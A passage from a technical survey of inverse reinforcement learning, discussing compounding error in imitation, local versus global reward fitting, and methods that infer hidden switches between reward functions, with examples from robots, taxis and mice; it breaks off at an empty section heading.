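Knowing the transition distribution does help. Rajaraman and colleagues propose an algorithm for this case that copies the expert in states the demonstrations cover and plans elsewhere so that its visits resemble the expert's. Its loss is at most of the order of $|\mathcal S|H^{3/2}/N$. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can improve on the exponent 3/2 in general when there are three or more states. For 1,000 steps, $H^{3/2}$ is about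 32 times smaller than $H^2$.

The gain comes from planning a recovery. A driver who has left the road can plan a way back only by knowing how the car responds to the wheel. GAIL and AIRL approximate this setting because they run their policies in the environment and observe what happens. Inverse reinforcement learning also usually assumes that the expert is optimal for the true reward, which can reduce the loss further. Rajaraman and colleagues use that assumption to reduce the loss to roughly $H/N$ on the family of tasks behind the 3/2 lower bound.

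Quadratic growth is not inevitable even for behaviour cloning, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed. They keep the usual log-likelihood objective and assume that the expert's policy belongs to a finite class $\Pi$. For a deterministic expert and $n$ demonstrations, the loss is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. If every step can earn 1, then $R=H$ and the loss grows only linearly with the horizon. The condition is that the policy shares its parameters across steps. Longer demonstrations then provide more data about the same parameters, so the error chance per step falls as the horizon grows, instead of staying at 0.001 as in the calculation above. If each step has a separate policy, the growth is quadratic again. It can also be quadratic for an expert who acts randomly, unless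 mistakes are cheap to undo.

In tests on a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues found that the loss, as a share of the achievable reward, did not grow with the horizon. Both tasks probably suit shared parameters, since walking further mostly repeats the same motion. A task that moves from grasping to placing suits them less. If ten stages have ten separate policies, each from a class as large as the original one, $\log|\Pi|$ is ten times larger, and so is the bound. A method that gives every stage its own policy as well as its own reward may therefore make compounding error worse, unless the stages need much simpler policies.

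Imitation is harder for robots because their actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learned policy's error when it is run can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast. The proof constructs two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner has too little data to tell apart. Any simple policy that imitates well on the demonstrated states destabilises one of the two systems, and small errors then grow.

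The result applies to smooth policies that are deterministic or add the same noise in every state. It also covers inverse reinforcement learning if the learner cannot interact further with the environment. Possible remedies are policies that commit to several actions at once, diffusion models (which can represent more complicated distributions over actions), and demonstrations that cover a wider range of states. The bound depends on the form of the learned policy, not on the algorithm that produced it, so splitting the reward is not a remedy by itself.

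### Matching the expert's visits

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods interact with the environment, and matching the expert's visits there already reduces compounding error. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) show in *Of Moments and Matching* that if a policy's average reward per step is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's under every reward in a chosen class, its total reward over $H$ steps falls short of the expert's by at most the order of $\epsilon H$. The corresponding bound for behaviour cloning is $\epsilon H^2$, and both bounds are tight. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, find the same contrast in discounted tasks without a fixed end, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces the horizon. The bound for cloning grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, while the bound for GAIL grows linearly, provided that training brings GAIL close to its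 objective.

$\epsilon$ measures a different error in each bound, so the bounds do not mean that the same policy loses less under one method than under the other. The policy that errs once in 1,000 steps and never recovers is wrong 0.1% of the time on the expert's states, so cloning treats it as nearly perfect. But when it runs by itself for 1,000 steps, it is off course for 36.8% of them. A method that compares visits detects this and keeps training.

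Its target is demanding, however, because the policy would need an error chance of about two in a million to be off course in only 0.1% of the steps. Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that if mistakes are irreversible, an error rate of $\kappa$ in a single state can reduce the total reward by an amount on the order of $\kappa H^2$, whichever method produced the policy.

In practice the methods can differ greatly. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, from a single demonstration. The table shows how far the total reward fell short of the expert's.

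| Horizon | Behaviour cloning | Occupancy matching |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 15.9 |
| 500 | 571 | −5.5 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33.2 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −31.8 |

Cloning's shortfall grows from about 0.03 to 3.1 per step, while occupancy matching's stays within roughly one standard deviation of zero. This does not contradict Foster and colleagues' bound, which gives no useful guarantee when $\log|\Pi|$ exceeds the number of demonstrations, as it surely does with a neural network and one demonstration.

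Xu and colleagues explain the success of occupancy matching with an example directly relevant to "redundant noise". An episode has two steps and starts in one of two good states, A or B, with equal probability. The expert's action leads to a good state, and the other action leads to a bad state with no exit. Two demonstrations start in A, then one stays in A and the other moves to B.

Cloning has no data on what to do in B at the first step, so it chooses at random there. It errs in a quarter of all episodes and loses both rewards each time, for an expected loss of 0.5. Matching visits at the first step alone would not help, because any first-step visit to B departs from the demonstrations, whichever action follows. But a policy that chose wrongly in B is in the bad state at the second step, where the expert never was. Matching visits at the second step therefore requires taking the right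 action in B at the first, which reduces the expected loss to zero.

Here the data on a later step supplies information about an earlier one, and fitting a reward to the first step alone would discard that information. For tasks in which any wrong action leads irreversibly to a bad state, Xu and colleagues prove that occupancy matching loses at most about one step's reward, however long the task. The proof assumes a finite number of states and known transitions. In other tasks the loss can still grow linearly with the horizon. Their worst case is a task whose states are not connected, so later steps carry no information about earlier ones.

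Compounding error is a weak argument against global rewards in particular, because inverse reinforcement learning with a global reward already reduces it, and local rewards do not provide the resets that would remove much of the rest. The case for splitting the reward must be based on interference or poor coverage.

### Interference in the fitted reward

A simple example shows how interference can arise. Suppose the reward has only one feature, whether the gripper is closed, with weight $\theta$. In every demonstration, the expert carries the cup for 40 steps with the gripper closed, then releases it and keeps the gripper open for 10 steps. Assume for simplicity that opening or closing the gripper doesn't affect later steps. The soft-optimal policy then has the gripper closed with the same probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ at every step. Maximum-entropy fitting makes the expected number of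 closed steps, $50p$, equal to the expert's 40, so $p=0.8$.

This policy opens the gripper in a fifth of the carrying steps and keeps it closed in four fifths of the steps where the expert has let go. If carrying takes 90 steps instead of 40, $p$ rises to 0.9. The policy then gets worse at releasing the cup, even though the demonstrations of releasing have not changed.

Two local rewards would solve the problem, one favouring a closed gripper and the other an open one. A single global reward would also solve it with one more feature, for whether the gripper is closed while the cup is on the shelf. More demonstrations of the same kind would not average out this distortion, so "noise" is a misleading name for it. It arises because the class of rewards is too small or the state lacks the information needed to tell the stages apart. The distortion should be smaller with a large neural network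 that receives the full state, at least with enough data.

Splitting the task also makes shared preferences harder to estimate. Some preferences, such as avoiding jerky movements, may apply throughout the task. A global reward can be fitted to data from all the steps, whereas each local reward is fitted only to data from its own stage.

The size of the interference in realistic tasks remains unclear. Neither Liu and colleagues nor any of these studies of the horizon measure it. A direct test would change only the demonstrations of grasping and measure how much the learned reward for placing changes.

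### Later stages that training seldom reaches

Poor coverage is a better-supported explanation. If a half-trained policy completes each stage with probability 1/2, it reaches the tenth stage in one episode out of 512, so 1,000 episodes provide about two visits. In adversarial imitation, the discriminator then has plenty of expert data from the tenth stage but almost no policy data to compare it with, so its reward for any other behaviour there is largely guesswork.

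In the worst case, the search for later stages takes exponentially long. If an expert always takes the same branch in a tree with two branches at every step, its path is one of more than a million after 20 steps. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the learned reward may also put a spurious bonus at the end of some other path, which the learner then has to search for. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that the number of interactions standard inverse reinforcement learning needs can grow exponentially with the horizon, just to come within half the optimal value of the expert.

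Their remedy is to start training episodes from states in the demonstrations. A robot can then practise placing before it has learned to grasp, and the number of interactions in each round of training grows only polynomially with the horizon. They tested the same adversarial reward learner with and without these starts on five simulated tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task. The tasks included controlling walking robots and moving an ant-like robot through large mazes. To make the walking tasks harder, they replaced some of the learner's actions at random.

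On four of the five tasks, the learner found good policies significantly faster when it could start from demonstrated states. In the mazes, where exploration is hardest, it did best when every episode started this way, but in the walking tasks it did better when only half of them did. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar speed-up on four other control tasks from adding expert data to the policy's training experience.

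The comparison by Swamy and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of poor coverage directly, because it changes where the learner starts but keeps the same kind of reward. However, it measures how fast the policy improves, not how accurate the reward is in the later stages. It also shows that better coverage does not require local rewards, though the method needs a simulator that can start from an arbitrary state, which is hard to do with a physical robot. Local rewards may be another way to guide exploration. For example, the 2021 paper *Learning from Guided Play* trains a separate discriminator for each of several tasks, with the stated aim of improving exploration.

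A result from Liu and colleagues may also point to poor coverage. In four simulated driving tasks, they trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the true distance to the destination, and it completed only 6–11% of the route. Interference cannot explain this failure, because the reward was not inferred from demonstrations. But the result does not establish that coverage was poor, because a reward for distance gives no direct guidance on avoiding other cars, and a collision may end the drive.

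Even with better coverage in training, the learner is not reset to expert states in use. Swamy and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that works backwards from the last step. At each step, it starts the learner in states the expert visited at that time, chooses a new reward, and trains a policy for that step while the policies already learned for later steps complete the episode. Each policy can therefore learn to compensate for weaknesses in the later ones. For instance, if a robot's arm tends to sag halfway to the shelf, the policy for an earlier step can learn to lift the cup higher than the expert did.

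Swamy and colleagues prove that the loss of this algorithm can grow with $H^2$, even though its reward changes at every step and is therefore as local in time as possible. A single early mistake may take the robot to states from which the later policies never trained. They therefore recommend mixing episodes that start from demonstrated states with ordinary episodes, in which the policy has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

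## Can one reward be kept and fitted piece by piece?

An analyst can keep one reward function for the whole task and still fit it locally, by comparing the expert only with nearby alternatives or only over short stretches of time. Researchers originally did this because maximum-entropy fitting requires a sum over all paths, $Z$, which is intractable for a robot arm.

### Fitting the reward near the demonstrated path

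Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, replace the sum with an approximation around each demonstration. They assume continuous actions, deterministic transitions and a fixed number of steps. Let $u$ be the list of all the actions in a demonstration, and $r(u)$ the total reward of the path that they produce. The maximum-entropy model gives $u$ the probability density $e^{r(u)}/\int e^{r(\tilde u)}\,d\tilde u$. Inside the integral, Levine and Koltun expand the total reward to second order:

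$$r(\tilde u)\approx r(u)+(\tilde u-u)^{\top}g+\tfrac12(\tilde u-u)^{\top}C(\tilde u-u),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the total reward at the demonstrated actions and $C$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. The integral is now Gaussian and has a closed form, so the log-likelihood becomes

$$\log P(u)\approx\tfrac12\,g^{\top}C^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log|-C|-\tfrac d2\log 2\pi,$$

with $d$ the number of action values in the path. Near a peak of the total reward, $C$ is negative definite. The first term is then zero if the gradient is zero and negative otherwise, so it penalises rewards under which a small change to the expert's actions would have paid off. The second term favours a sharp peak. It also excludes the reward that is zero everywhere, which has no gradient but no curvature either, so that the logarithm goes to minus infinity.

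Suppose the only action is the height $u$ to which the robot lifts the cup, and the reward is $-\tfrac c2(u-m)^2$. Three demonstrations at 19, 20 and 21 cm give $m=20$ and $c=1.5$. If the demonstrations agreed more closely, $c$ would be larger.

The formula uses only derivatives at the demonstrated path, so the expert need only be locally optimal. This means that no small change would improve the path, though a very different path may be better. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poor route. Suppose another route has a total reward higher by 3 and an equally wide peak. The full model gives the driver's route a probability of about 5%, so a global fit will distort the weights to make the driver's route look better. The local fit avoids this distortion because it ignores the other route.

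In a navigation test on a plane, the true reward had a peak in the centre and four pits around it. Given enough locally optimal demonstrations, Levine and Koltun's method found the correct policy, and standard maximum-entropy fitting did not. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of dropping the assumption that demonstrations are globally optimal, because the standard method also had to divide the plane into a coarse grid. On a simulated arm, this kind of grid became intractable with more than two links.

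The disadvantage is that the expert's choice between distant paths no longer provides evidence. If a driver takes a long route to avoid a toll, a global comparison with the toll road can reveal that the driver dislikes tolls. Small changes in steering do not change the toll, so the toll contributes nothing to $g$ or $C$, and the data do not determine its weight. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that their method does not use the expert's global optimality when it exists.

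They also note that the method is poorly suited to discontinuous features. This matters for tasks with stages, because the feature that marks the end of a stage is often discontinuous. For example, a feature for "the cup is on the shelf" jumps from 0 to 1 and has a derivative of zero everywhere else.

### Matching short stretches of the task

Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the fitting local in time. They learn a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. It consists of a neural network that scores states, with parameters $\theta$, and a fixed quadratic penalty on the controls. At each time step, the algorithm does the following:

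1. From the learner's current state, sample many action sequences of $k$ steps and run each of them in a simulator.
2. Weight the sequences so that those with a low cost under the current $\theta$ count exponentially more.
3. Compare the states in the weighted sequences with those in the demonstrated stretches that start at the same time step. Lower the cost of the expert's states and raise the cost of the planned ones.
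4. Average the sequences into a plan, carry out its first action only, and repeat from the new state.

The update in the third step is the maximum-entropy gradient computed over $k$ steps instead of the whole episode. All the stretches update the same $\theta$, so the local comparisons combine into one cost function. The demonstrations do not need to include actions, but the simulator must be able to restart from any state the learner reaches.

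The length of the stretches, $k$, affects both the learner's final score and the number of simulator steps it needs. On the one-legged robot Hopper, with episodes of 1,000 steps, the expert scored 3,222. With $k=5$ the learner improved quickly but stopped at about 1,100. With $k=20$ it reached 3,072 and needed fewer than a million simulator steps to settle above 3,000. With $k=100$ it reached 3,083 but needed more than ten million steps.

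A short plan cannot take account of anything beyond its end. If the expert starts reaching for the cup 50 steps before the cup arrives on the shelf, and the plan covers only $k = 20$ steps, a cost that applies only at the shelf cannot explain the reaching. The learned cost has to apply along the way, so it partly acts as a value function. It may therefore be a good training signal for this planner but a misleading account of what the expert wanted. Xu, Gao and Hsu warn that the cost may be tied to the optimiser, and leave open whether it works with a different one.

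### What the error bound guarantees

Xu, Gao and Hsu prove a bound on how far the learner's states can drift from the expert's. Suppose that at every step the planned action sequences differ from the expert's by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of less than $\epsilon$. Then the total variation distance between the states that the two visit over $H$ steps is less than $H\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. (Both quantities measure how different two distributions are, and the second is never more than 1.)

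The proof needs $k$ to be much smaller than $H$, and the match has to hold in the states that the learner reaches, not just in the expert's. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* ensures this by assuming "one-step recoverability", which means that from wherever the learner is, some policy could return it to the expert's distribution of states in a single step. The algorithm never runs this policy, and Xu, Gao and Hsu consider the assumption natural because constant replanning keeps deviations small. But a robot that has dropped the cup can't get it back into the gripper in one step. The assumption excludes the irreversible early mistakes that make compounding error serious, and when recovery takes only one step, even a cloned policy's loss grows only linearly with the length of the task.

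They also conclude that the total cost exceeds the expert's by an amount linear in $H$, but this does not follow from the theorem. The two distributions are averages over the $H$ steps, so the theorem's linear bound applies to the gap in average cost per step. The gap in total cost is $H$ times larger, so its bound is quadratic in $H$. A tighter inequality in the proof improves this to the order of $H^{3/2}$ for fixed $k$ and $\epsilon$, which is still not linear.

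### Results with and without noise

The benchmark results are more encouraging than the theory. Xu, Gao and Hsu compared their method with GAIL, AIRL and f-IRL, which matches the distribution of states over the whole task. They added random noise to the expert's controls, so the demonstrations show an optimal intention carried out imperfectly. The table gives the learner's return as a percentage of the expert's at the same noise level.

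| Task | Receding horizon, no noise | f-IRL, no noise | Receding horizon, high noise | f-IRL, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 105 | 76 | 120 | 74 |
| Hopper | 95 | 96 | 96 | 43 |
| Walker2d | 99 | 99 | 95 | 78 |
| Ant | 86 | 87 | 91 | 78 |
| CarRacing (from images) | 40 | 9 | 19 | 0 |

GAIL and AIRL did worse than the receding-horizon method throughout. AIRL reached 1% or less of the expert's return on Hopper and Walker2d even without noise, so f-IRL is the more informative comparison. A high percentage under noise can still mean a low return, because noise cut the expert's own return on Ant from 5,759 to 253.

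The advantage under noise is weak evidence for local fitting, because the receding-horizon method also models the noise, and Xu, Gao and Hsu attribute the advantage to this. Without noise, the two methods perform almost equally well on the three walking robots. The gains on LunarLander and CarRacing could come from local fitting, but the receding-horizon method also replans with a simulator at every step, while the methods it is compared with train a policy network.

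### When the fitting horizon is shorter than the expert's

On Hopper, a shorter planning horizon mainly saved computation. It can also improve accuracy when demonstrations are scarce, according to Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They let the discount factor used in fitting, $\hat\gamma$, be smaller than the expert's own, $\gamma_0$, and explain the benefit as a trade-off. If $\hat\gamma$ is large, many different policies are optimal for some reward, so a few demonstrations can easily be consistent with the wrong one. If it is small, the fit leaves out delayed consequences that the expert cared about. For $N$ recorded state-action pairs, their bound on the loss is

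$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|\mathcal S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}}+\frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\Pi_{\hat\gamma}$ is the set of policies that can be optimal at $\hat\gamma$, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence. The first term grows with $\hat\gamma$, and the second shrinks to zero as $\hat\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$.

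The bound is better read as an intuition than as a result. The theorem in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has an error that shrinks as $N$ grows, but the derivation in the appendix gives one that grows with $\sqrt N$. The claim that $\Pi_{\hat\gamma}$ contains a single policy at $\hat\gamma=0$ holds only if every permitted reward favours the same immediate action in each state. Otherwise, a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does would fit any deterministic expert without looking ahead. The bound is also very loose. With $\gamma_0=0.99$ and $\hat\gamma=0.9$, its second term alone is 90% of the largest possible loss.

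The case therefore depends on the experiments. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu used four kinds of grid task with 100 or 225 states and an expert with $\gamma_0=0.99$, and they counted the states where the learned policy and the expert chose different actions. With limited data, the count typically fell as $\hat\gamma$ rose, then climbed steeply. The best $\hat\gamma$ was below 0.99 in all four tasks and for every amount of data. It was high with very little data, because looking ahead helps to guess actions in states without data. It was lower with a moderate amount and rose again with more.

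An analyst can find a good value of $\hat\gamma$ without knowing the true reward. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu fitted rewards to 80% of the data with 20 candidate values and kept the value that best predicted the remaining 20%. It did almost as well as the best one available.

Two features of the tests may exaggerate the benefit of a short horizon. The tests of maximum-entropy fitting varied the number of steps instead of the discount factor, and used new demonstrations for each horizon while holding the total number of recorded states constant. A horizon of 5 therefore had four times as many random starting points as the true horizon of 20, and probably better coverage of the grid. The tests of the other algorithm, a linear program adapted from Ng and Russell, omitted the usual penalty on large rewards to isolate the effect of the horizon. A short horizon may help less when another safeguard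 against overfitting is in place. The tasks also had no stages.

### One reward from several designed ones

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) divides the problem by environment instead of by time. A designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the algorithm infers one common reward from them. Because the input is designed rewards, not demonstrations, this is not inverse reinforcement learning in the usual sense, but the inference is similar.

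It treats each designed reward as evidence. Let $\xi_i$ be the best path in environment $i$ under the reward designed for it. The assumption is that $\xi_i$ also scores well under the common reward $R(\cdot\,;\theta)$, which gives

$$P(\theta\mid\text{designs})\propto P(\theta)\prod_i\frac{\exp\big(\beta R(\xi_i;\theta)\big)}{Z_i(\theta)}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliable the designer is, and $Z_i(\theta)$ normalises over the rewards the designer might have written. If a room contains no vase, the weight on vases cancels out, so what the designer wrote about vases for that room has no influence. The robot then plans with the average of the inferred rewards.

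Ratner and colleagues tested the scheme with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 people on a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person, a vase and a table. Separate design took 51.4% less time on average than designing one reward for all environments at once. It also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the reward lost relative to the best path. Participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The experimenters showed participants the path the robot should take, which is easier than working it out themselves.

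Part of the gain from separate design might have come from the statistical inference rather than from dividing the work. To check, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the jointly designed rewards. Separate design still had significantly lower regret in both studies, so dividing the work did help.

Division helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two features, or with all five, the two procedures performed about equally well. The reduction in time was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Division therefore helps when each piece is simpler than the whole. The same may be true of division into stages, but these studies did not test that.

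### Conflicting goals in the same state

Local fitting makes large continuous problems tractable, and Levine and Koltun's version works even when the expert chose a poor route. But local fitting does little to make up for demonstrations with poor coverage. The receding-horizon method compares the learner with what the expert did at the same time step, so a learner still grasping an object at step 50 may be compared with an expert already placing it.

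Fitting a single reward piece by piece also doesn't remove interference between steps. If the only feature is whether the gripper is closed, the reward has only one weight, so fitting that weight one step at a time gives the same compromise between carrying and releasing as fitting it to the whole episode.

The problem is most severe when the expert's goals conflict in the same state, as in the walk from Middle to Water and back through Middle to Home. A planner that always looks $k$ steps ahead under a fixed reward chooses each move with the same probability on both visits to Middle, so the walk's probability is again at most 1/4 for any $k$. With rewards on cells and one-step stretches, the best fit gives the walk a probability of 1/16, barely more than the 1/18 it would have if every move were random.

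Ratner and colleagues' scheme has the same limitation. A designer could write one reward for a thirsty walker and another for a walker who has drunk, but no common reward can be consistent with both unless thirst is one of its features. Two local rewards that switch at Water can make the probability of the walk arbitrarily close to 1, if the analyst knows where the switch is.

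## How do methods infer hidden switches between rewards?

An observer usually has no record of when an expert switches from one local reward to another. Fitting a reward to each segment between switches would be an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problem if the segments were known, and it would be fairly easy to work out which reward best explains each action if the rewards were known. Since both are unknown, most methods guess the segments and the rewards, then improve each guess in turn.

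At each step $t$, a hidden intention $z_t$ selects one of $K$ reward functions, and the expert follows the soft-optimal policy $\pi_k$ for the selected reward $r_k$. A switching rule gives the probability of each intention at the next step. If the rule depends only on the previous intention, the probability of the actions and intentions together is

$$p(z_1)\,\pi_{z_1}(a_1\mid s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{H}p(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\,\pi_{z_t}(a_t\mid s_t),$$

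leaving out the transition probabilities of the environment. The methods differ mainly in what the switching rule may depend on. They all let each policy plan as if its own reward will stay in force for good, so they do not describe an expert who picks the pond nearer Home because going home comes next.

### One round of expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation, the usual algorithm for fitting this model, alternates between two steps. The expectation step computes the probability of each intention at each time step, given the whole demonstration and the current estimates of the rewards and switching rule. The maximisation step then refits both, using those probabilities as weights.

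Take the corridor of Home, Middle and Water again, with one intention for water and one for home. The expert is in Middle and steps left, towards Home. Under the current guesses, the water policy does this with probability 0.1 and the home policy with probability 0.8. Suppose the earlier steps make water the likelier intention, with probability 0.7. By Bayes' rule, the probability of water after the step left is

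$$\frac{0.7\times0.1}{0.7\times0.1+0.3\times0.8}=\frac{0.07}{0.31}\approx0.23.$$

The next action is also evidence about the intention in Middle. Suppose the expert then stays at Home, which has probability 0.05 under the water policy and 0.9 under the home policy, and that the intention changes with probability 0.1 per step. If the intention in Middle was water, the probability of staying at Home was $0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.9=0.135$. If it was home, the probability was 0.815. Multiplying the two terms above by these probabilities lowers the probability of water to about 0.05. The forward-backward algorithm does this calculation for every step in two passes through the demonstration, in time proportional to $HK^2$.

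In the maximisation step, the step left from Middle counts as 0.05 of an observation for the water reward and 0.95 for the home reward. The method chooses each reward $r_k$ to maximise the weighted log-likelihood $\sum_t w_{t,k}\log\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)$, where $w_{t,k}$ is the probability of intention $k$ at step $t$. The new probability of switching from water to home is the expected number of such switches divided by the expected number of steps spent on water. When further rounds stop improving the fit, the Viterbi algorithm finds the most likely sequence of intentions, which divides the demonstration into segments.

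### Subgoals with no rule for switching

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) uses a model in which the number of local rewards can grow with the data. Each local reward is a constant at one state, called the subgoal, and zero elsewhere. Every recorded state-action pair belongs to one subgoal. Before considering the action, the model assigns a pair to an existing subgoal with probability proportional to the number of pairs it already has, or to a new subgoal with probability proportional to a constant $\alpha$. For example, if two subgoals have eight and two pairs and $\alpha=1$, the probabilities are 8/11 for the first, 2/11 for the second and 1/11 for a new one. A sampling algorithm then assigns pairs by combining these probabilities with how well each subgoal explains the action.

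This prior ignores where and when the expert acted, as Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, so shuffling the observations would not change it. The model can therefore infer a change of subgoal from a single clumsy movement, even when the expert pursued the same subgoal just before and after. The model also has no sensible way to predict behaviour in a new state, because it gives the same subgoal probabilities everywhere.

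Šošić and colleagues found a second fault, in the soft-optimal policy. Corners and walls get high probability as subgoals even when the demonstrations don't support them, because an agent that keeps bumping into a wall stays where it is and collects the reward repeatedly. They therefore rescale the long-run values of the actions in each state so that the best action has value 1 and the worst has value 0. Multiplying the reward by a constant then no longer changes how competent the expert appears.

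### Learning where switches happen

A transport authority might want to know where drivers change their minds about a route, which requires an explicit switching rule. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015) let the probability of a switch depend on the current reward and on features of the current state. Because the rule uses features, it also predicts switches in states that no demonstration visits. They fit the rule and the rewards together by expectation-maximisation, starting from 20 random initial guesses and keeping the best result.

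Nguyen and colleagues first tested the method on two simulated grids of 25 cells. In one, the expert preferred either land or water and could change preference at only two cells. In the other, the expert headed for a destination but sometimes turned back at a barrier, with probability 0.269. When they removed every demonstration that visited one of the barrier cells, the learned rule still predicted the switching there accurately. On both grids, the fitted model's likelihood came close to the likelihood under the expert's true rewards. A method that allows several rewards but only one per trajectory did much worse.

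The real data were GPS traces of 59 Singapore taxis with the same origin and destination, on a network of 193 road segments. One learned reward penalised distance from the destination heavily (weight −49) and the other mildly (−9.2). The second reward gave its largest weight to Depot Road, so Nguyen and colleagues interpret it as an intention to take a detour. Drivers with this intention tended to keep it in slow traffic and to drop it when they could drive fast. The comparison method found two intentions, both to drive directly.

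The likelihood scores for the taxis are weak evidence, however, because they cover all 59 trajectories, including those used for fitting. The comparison method is a special case of the larger model, so the larger model must fit the training data at least as well if the search finds the best fit.

In the published NIPS reviews of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, the referees raised several doubts that also apply to later methods. The user must supply the number of rewards and the transition distribution, and the search can get stuck in a local optimum. One referee suspected that the single-reward method did badly on the grids only because the reward had two or three features. Nguyen and colleagues replied that more features would make one reward sufficient in some cases, but that they were interested in the other cases. On the grid of land and water,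 more features of the cells would probably not have been enough, because the expert could pass through the same cell with either preference. An observer would also need to remember the expert's earlier choices.

Another referee asked why the taxi's speed could not be part of the reward. The reply was that drivers discover the speed only when they reach a road, so they cannot use it to plan beforehand. The same reasoning supports policies that do not anticipate switches, at least when the cause of the switch comes as a surprise. It is less convincing for an expert who knows that placing follows grasping.

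### Grouping by place or by time

Šošić and colleagues do not fix the number of subgoals in advance, but they make nearby observations likely to share one. In the spatial version of their method, each state links to another state, more likely one the expert could reach quickly, and all the states connected by links share a subgoal. In the temporal version, the links join observations that are close in time. Only the temporal version can explain an expert who leaves Middle first to the right and then to the left, because the spatial version gives every state one subgoal.

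The temporal version located subgoals with over 70% less error on average than Michini and How's method in a test on eight recorded movements of a robot arm that a person guided by hand. The experimenters chose the reference subgoals by segmenting the recordings themselves, so the result shows agreement with human judgement about where one movement ends and the next begins.

Šošić and colleagues tested the spatial version in random environments with 100 states and ten actions. They gave some of the states a reward and measured how much of the achievable value each learned policy lost. When few states had rewards, both subgoal methods did far better than methods with a global reward. When many did, Michini and How's method did much worse, but the spatial version surprisingly still beat all the baselines, including maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

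A method with local rewards performed best in these tests even though the expert had one fixed, global reward. Šošić and colleagues note that the spatial version can produce any optimal policy by giving every state its own subgoal. Its advantage with limited data probably comes from assuming that neighbouring states have similar subgoals, which helps it generalise whether or not the expert actually has subgoals.

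### Gradual drift or sudden switches

An animal's motives may change gradually, as hunger might fade during a meal. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), by Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow, therefore models the reward as a weighted sum of a few maps of the environment. One map might peak at the water and another at home. The weights drift over time, each changing by a small random amount at every step.

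Hierarchical inverse Q-learning returns to sudden switches. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, use the rule $p(z_t\mid z_{t-1})$, under which the next intention depends only on the present one. To fit the rewards, they extend a fast method that Gabriel Kalweit and colleagues had developed for a single fixed reward. For a soft-optimal policy, the difference between the long-run values of two actions equals the difference between their log-probabilities:

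$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(b\mid s).$$

The observed action frequencies thus give the value differences directly. Subtracting the discounted future value of each action leaves a system of linear equations for the rewards. Least squares solves this system without a long search. A second version of the method learns from samples and does not need the transition distribution.

In a simulation, an expert headed for a destination on a 25-cell grid. Each time it hit a barrier, it changed its intention with probability 0.3, and at the eighth step it gave up with probability 0.5. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted held-out behaviour better than dynamic inverse reinforcement learning did. Zhu and colleagues conclude from this result and from mouse data that a step function describes changes of intention better than a smooth function.

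The comparison does not isolate the effect of abrupt switches. The method by Zhu and colleagues already performed better with a single intention, where neither method has any switching or drift. They attribute this to the closed-form solution for the rewards, which presumably also explains some of the advantage with two intentions. They tried to make the smooth method change more abruptly by raising the variance of its weights from 0.01 to 10, but this had little effect on the rewards it learned.

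Animals may well do both. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that allows for either kind of change. In mice hunting crickets, it identified a small set of objectives that the animals switched between. In mice learning to navigate a labyrinth with cues, it inferred how their internal rewards changed as they learned.

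### Mice in a labyrinth

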